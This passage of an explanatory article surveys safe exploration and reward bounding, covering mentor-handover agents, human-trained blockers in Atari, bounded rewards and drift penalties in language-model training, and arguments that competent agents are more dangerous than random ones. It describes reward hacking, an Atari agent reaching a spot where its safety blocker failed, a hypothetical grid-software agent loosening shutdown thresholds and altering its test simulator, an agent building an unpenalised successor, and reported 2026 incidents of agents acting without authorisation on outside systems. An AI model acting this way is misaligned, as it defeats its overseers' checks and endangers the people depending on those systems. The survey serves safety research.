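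The agent must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, but it doesn't need to know L or observe its chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only their sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. They concede that detecting unfamiliarity is difficult. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be almost as reckless.

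### Imagining a worse penalty

An agent could also treat novelty as a sign of danger. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but which starts out believing that it could receive a reward of −L. It never has to receive this penalty to become cautious. Once it is used to good rewards, it believes that a new scheme could gain it little but lose it a great deal.

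Suppose L is 99 and the agent can count on a value of 0.9 by carrying on as before, on a scale where the maximum reward forever is worth 1. A new scheme is worth 1 if it works and −99 if it leads to permanent disaster, which has probability p. The expected value of the scheme is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

The agent refuses if this is below 0.9, so it won't accept a chance of disaster above 0.1 percent.

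The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or lower. If every available plan had the same possible outcomes as the scheme, the agent would hand over control when even the safest plan had at least a 2 percent chance of disaster. The mentor acts for one step, and then the agent checks its prediction again. The agent also hands over control at random for longer periods to learn from what the mentor does.

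The agent estimates the chance of disaster in a situation it has never seen by considering every computer program that could describe its environment, with more weight on shorter programs. For any event that has never happened, some program predicts ordinary rewards until the event occurs and −L forever afterwards. The agent's past experience can't rule that program out. If a short rule can pick out the event, the program is also short, so the agent gives it significant weight.

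Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem says that the agent hands over whenever a short enough rule could single out the present moment. They measure this by the probability, M, that a randomly chosen program reading the agent's history would stop exactly there. The agent hands over if M is at least C/(L + 1), where C is a fixed constant. A consequence of the theorem is easier to apply:

L ≥ 2^(K + c)

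K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognise a given kind of event, and c is another fixed constant, for which Ebtekar and Cohen don't give a value. If L is at least this large, the agent will never cause such an event on its own before a mentor has caused one. The required L doubles with each extra bit of K. When K is 20, it is about a million even if c is zero.

Their capability theorem guarantees that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, except on a share of steps that goes to zero. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any positive ε. Cohen and colleagues' result does not apply here because the agent has to match only its mentors, not the best possible policy. It can still outperform them, as long as it does not cause simple events that they have never caused.

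The mentors have to do a lot of work first. At step t, the agent begins a random handover to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a handover at the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts alone for about 100 steps before beginning one. The mentors are then in charge about 70 percent of the time, which falls to about 26 percent by the billionth step.

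Handovers for safety are additional. Their expected number has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs:

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

Here w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true description of its environment. The limit grows in proportion to L, so protecting against more complicated events may require much more help.

Nobody can build this agent exactly as described, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate them but report no experiments. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. A large enough L would stop it from curing a disease if the cure were a simple event that no mentor had ever caused. The guarantee weakens once a mentor has caused an event, and it assumes that the mentors never cause a catastrophe. The agent might also build a successor without the imagined penalty,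 and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### The price of a human overseer

Saunders and colleagues tested a more practical arrangement in their Atari experiments. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The agent could therefore learn from a catastrophic action without carrying it out. A program called the Blocker, which had learned from the person's decisions, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

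The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. Without retraining, it also worked in Pong on agents with different designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, where there were more ways to die, it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate deaths.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent discovered that it could repeat the first level for more points by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data probably included no deaths in that position, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent's search for reward had led it to a situation where the Blocker failed, and the failure continued until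 someone noticed it. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

They estimate the cost of the human's time as:

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from, so the person had to oversee the agent for about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the person had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent can therefore require much longer oversight, because it produces so few examples of catastrophes.

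Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch an agent play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge for at least a year, because the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge. They suggest calling the person back only when the agent approaches somewhere new, but the program that decides when to call would again have to recognise unfamiliar situations, and it must never miss a new danger.

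The overseer could prevent every catastrophe in these experiments at the last moment. If the fatal mistake comes hundreds of frames before the accident, the overseer has to understand the task well enough to foresee the accident. Cohen and colleagues think that blocking the agent's actions is better than handing control to a person if the overseer can reliably recognise danger, because blocking interferes less with the agent. But they expect that in complicated environments, a person who would never take a dangerous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise when an agent begins one. In that case, letting the person choose the action is safer.

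Robotics researchers are now trying to automate more of this work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that let people intervene while a robot learns still generally rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper describes a system in which a separate agent decides when to step in, supplies the correction and decides when to return control. This agent learns alongside the robot's policy, so it also starts with much to learn, and a human operator remains ready to take over.

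## Do these techniques protect the training of language models?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once a model has learned to predict existing text, companies usually train it further with reinforcement learning, again limiting rewards and adjusting exploration. Limiting rewards reduces one kind of reward hacking, but there is much less evidence that either technique prevents harmful actions, partly because researchers mostly measure the quality of a model's answers.

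### Text as a sequence of actions

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, each action chooses the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The reward depends only on the finished text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. Its score is the reward. For tasks with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0 instead.

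A language model explores by drawing each token at random from probabilities set by the softmax formula with a temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a token has a probability of 0.1 percent and a single other token has the rest. Raising the temperature to 1.5 makes the rare token's probability about 1 percent, and lowering it to 0.5 makes it about one in a million. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of picking an odd token at each step, 63 percent of its 1,000-token responses will contain at least one.

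A bad response during training is usually harmless, like a lost Atari game, because a program scores it and nobody acts on it. Tool calls are more dangerous because another program runs the model's commands, which may delete a file or send a message. For a model without tools, the main danger is that the finished policy behaves badly, usually because of reward hacking rather than unsafe exploration.

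### Bounded rewards in preference training

A reward model's scores have no natural upper limit. The model learns a score r for each response so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is:

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A language model that pursues ever higher scores eventually finds responses that the reward model overrates, such as long or repetitive ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response from the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

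reward = σ(r − r_ref)

A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores a point higher gets 0.73, and one that scores four points higher gets 0.982. A fifth point adds only 0.011, so the model gains little from extreme scores. Unlike a hard clip, the function still gives a higher-scoring response a slightly higher reward.

Fu and colleagues tested several methods on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using PPO and about 33,000 training examples. Another language model then judged how often each trained model's responses beat the starting model's. The table shows the results after one pass through the data, corrected for response length.

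| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping did not prevent the collapse, and the clipped model's responses were more than three times as long as the starting model's. Clipping probably failed because its upper limit rose with the running average as the model found higher scores. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, a reward cap, which is a fixed upper limit on the reward, did reduce reward hacking.

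Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with unshaped rewards on four base models. With PPO and no shaping, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed, while PAR kept both models stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without PAR. PAR also made less difference with GRPO, which does not use a separate network to estimate values. They take this as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from steadier value estimates, which is close to the original reason for clipping Atari rewards.

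These results are good evidence that a well-chosen bound can prevent a model from getting worse as training continues. PAR mainly kept the model good for longer, so engineers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. It did little to improve the best version reached during training. The tests covered only dialogue and didn't count harmful actions.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each component added to a shaped reward gives the model something new to exploit.

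### How a bound limits drift

Designers usually combine the reward with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the new and original models give to response y. If training maximises the average reward minus β times this penalty, the best policy is:

P(y) = Q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

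Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that if rewards stay between 0 and B, the drift is at most proportional to B/β. The formula also implies that a response can become at most e^(B/β) times as likely as before. With B at 3 and β at 1, that factor is about 20, so a response that started at 1 in 1,000,000 can reach at most about 1 in 50,000.

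This protection also prevents any response from becoming more than 20 times less likely. If the original model issues a destructive command once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy still issues it at least once in about 20,000, however harmful it is. As with the delivery robot, limiting only gains would let the designer use a larger penalty for such commands.

A cap can also make excellent responses look no better than acceptable ones, as Wang and colleagues explain. They tested a cap on Qwen3-8B by using the reward to steer the model as it wrote, without retraining it. With one steering method, the average score was 2.96 with a cap, 3.10 with the original reward and 3.37 with a smooth bounded reward centred on a different threshold for each prompt. With another, the cap scored slightly higher than the original reward, at 3.29 against 3.26, but the smooth reward again scored highest, at 3.40.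 They leave tests of their method during training to future work.

### When a penalty for drifting fails

The KL penalty is an average, so it may be very small even if a model occasionally produces a response with an enormous reward. Suppose the original model produces responses that score above t with probability q, and the trained model produces them with probability p. When p is small but much larger than q, the penalty is roughly p × ln(p/q). If p is 10/t, these responses contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The table shows the penalty for two ways high scores could become rarer.

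| Score t | Penalty if q = e^(−t) | Penalty if q = e^(−√t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.95 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

In the middle column, high scores become rare quickly, and the penalty stays close to 10. In the right-hand column, the scores are heavy-tailed, and the penalty approaches zero as the model gives rarer and more extreme responses. The model could gain 1,000 with a penalty almost as small.

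If the extreme scores are errors by the reward model, the trained model may behave as before almost all the time but occasionally produce a worthless response with a huge score. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the reward grows without limit while the model becomes no more useful. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Catastrophic Goodhart needn't involve irreparable harm.

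A bounded reward prevents a few responses with extreme reward errors from dominating the average. If the maximum reward is 1, responses that make up 1 percent of the total can contribute at most 0.01 to the average. The bound must apply to each response, because if the designer bounds only the average, a few extreme errors can bring it close to the maximum, and the model can then reduce its penalty by staying almost unchanged.

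Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would incur a KL penalty of about 13 and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. So the failure seems unlikely with these reward models, but they warn that future ones could have heavy-tailed errors.

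The designer could also change the penalty instead of bounding the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend the Rényi divergence, which in one version is:

ln Σ P(y)² / Q(y)

Squaring the new probability penalizes large increases much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, the penalty is about 22 at a score of 1,000 and 977 at a score of a million, so extreme responses are no longer lightly penalized. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

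In their main training experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, they created heavy tails by raising rewards to as much as the tenth power. Stronger versions of the Rényi penalty then gave steadier results than the KL penalty. This supports using the Rényi penalty when heavy tails occur, but doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary training.

### Exploration in training on checkable tasks

When a program marks each answer as 1 or 0, the reward is already bounded and clipping it to the usual range changes nothing. But a common training method can still hide the size of a penalty if the designer adds one. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage of:

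A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this kind of training depends more on how responses rank within their group than on the absolute size of the rewards. Suppose a model with tools faces the delivery robot's choice. It produces eight cautious responses, which earn 0.5 each, and eight risky ones. Each risky response has a 5 percent chance of destroying something and earning −100, and otherwise earns 1.

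If nothing goes wrong, every risky response has an advantage of +1 and every cautious one has −1. If one risky response causes damage, its advantage is about −3.9, but the penalty also increases the standard deviation, so the cautious responses get only about +0.25. Averaged over all the possible results, a risky response has an advantage of about +0.57. Training therefore makes risky responses more common, although their true average reward is −4.05.

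In this example, training favours caution only when the accident rate exceeds about 16 percent. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation would lower the threshold to the correct 0.5 percent.

Designers control exploration in language model training by setting the sampling temperature and monitoring the policy's entropy. Some researchers try to stop entropy from falling too far, because a model that always gives the same answer can't discover a better one. Others have deliberately lowered it and reported better results.

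In December 2025, Chen and colleagues investigated this disagreement by training models with random rewards, where a coin toss decides whether an answer gets 1 or 0. Earlier researchers had found that such rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen-Math models, perhaps because those models had already seen the test problems. Chen and colleagues found similar gains in two other model families, Llama and QwQ. Clipping the probability ratio, as PPO does, lowered entropy during this training, but lower entropy did not by itself guarantee better scores.

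According to Chen and colleagues, other researchers argued in 2025 that a fixed limit on the probability ratio favours tokens that are already likely. With a margin of 0.2, a token with a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent before the limit takes effect, while one with a probability of 0.1 percent can rise only to 0.12 percent. At that rate, the rare token needs 35 rounds of training to reach 50 percent.

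*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes some training methods that allow separate lower and upper limits. An upper margin of 0.28 would reduce the 35 rounds to 26. Chen and colleagues find that the bias towards likely tokens provides no meaningful learning signal, so they dispute that it explains the gains from random rewards.

A tight upper limit stops one lucky reward from turning a rare dangerous action into a habit, but it slows the discovery of useful rare actions just as much. The lower limit also slows the unlearning of bad habits. With a margin of 0.2, a dangerous token's probability takes 28 rounds to fall from 50 percent to below 0.1 percent.

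Chen and colleagues mostly tested their models on MATH500, a set of math problems where a wrong answer harms nobody. Their results are about accuracy and don't show whether lower entropy or tighter ratio limits would reduce harmful tool calls.

### Random accidents and competent ones

The argument for exploring less rests on the assumption that random actions cause accidents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that in very capable agents, competence is more dangerous than random actions. They consider an agent that judges its actions only by their outcomes and pursues a reward that imperfectly represents what its designer wants.

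One example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. But a highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. It might also alter the simulator that tests its code. These changes could cause a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information the reward must contain about the designer's true preferences to avoid such results:

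bits of information ≥ D(v, u) / p

Here v is the lowest acceptable average result. The number u is slightly above the result that a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal, and p is the highest chance that it could bring about any one particular outcome. The function D measures the gap between v and u:

D(v, u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

If v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the reward must contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, because specifying even one outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need many alternatives. That estimate depends on quantities nobody can measure. For D alone to reach a terabyte with v at 0.5, u would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

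The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Teaching the agent that one blackout is bad would therefore teach it nothing about a similar blackout. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, and argue that the amount of information required would probably still be too large. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

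Clipping doesn't solve this problem. The designer's true reward is already between −1 and +1, and the theorem covers substitutes for it whether or not they are clipped. Clipping can't add information about what the designer wants, and it may remove some.

Whether random behaviour is safe depends on the environment. It is unsafe for the robot beside the drop, but much more likely to be safe when a disaster requires many correct steps. An agent that typed tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token command about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. The two views also differ on how severe an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. If catastrophe means irreparable harm, a humanoid robot that falls over and breaks has suffered one, but Marklund and colleagues use a falling robot as an example of harmless incompetence.

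During training, language models choose tokens at random from probabilities they learned from human text, so their random choices include working commands. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a destructive command in each attempt, and training uses 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, the expected number of destructive commands is 16. A lower temperature would reduce that number if the command was an unlikely choice, but increase it if the model had learned to favour the command.

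Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can produce better results than random behaviour, even when the reward contains little information. They mention limiting optimisation by keeping the model close to its original policy or by stopping training early. A bounded reward can help keep the model close to that policy, since B and β together limit how much more likely any response can become. But they prove only that some suitable reward and amount of optimisation exist, and don't show how to find them.

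They also suggest letting the designer correct the reward as the agent acts, which resembles asking a mentor. They leave open under what conditions language models are safe if companies stop training them before release, because such models no longer explicitly optimise a reward.

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on outside systems during training or testing, and both companies paused some of their training. Anthropic reported in August that its pause had lasted several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

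These incidents suggest that competence brings its own dangers, since an agent choosing tokens blindly would be very unlikely to affect an outside system. They don't confirm the theorem, which concerns far more capable agents and much worse outcomes. They also don't show whether tighter reward limits or less exploration would have helped, which would take a controlled comparison of the same agents under different settings. If an agent is no longer learning when it is tested, a reward limit can affect its behaviour only through its earlier training.
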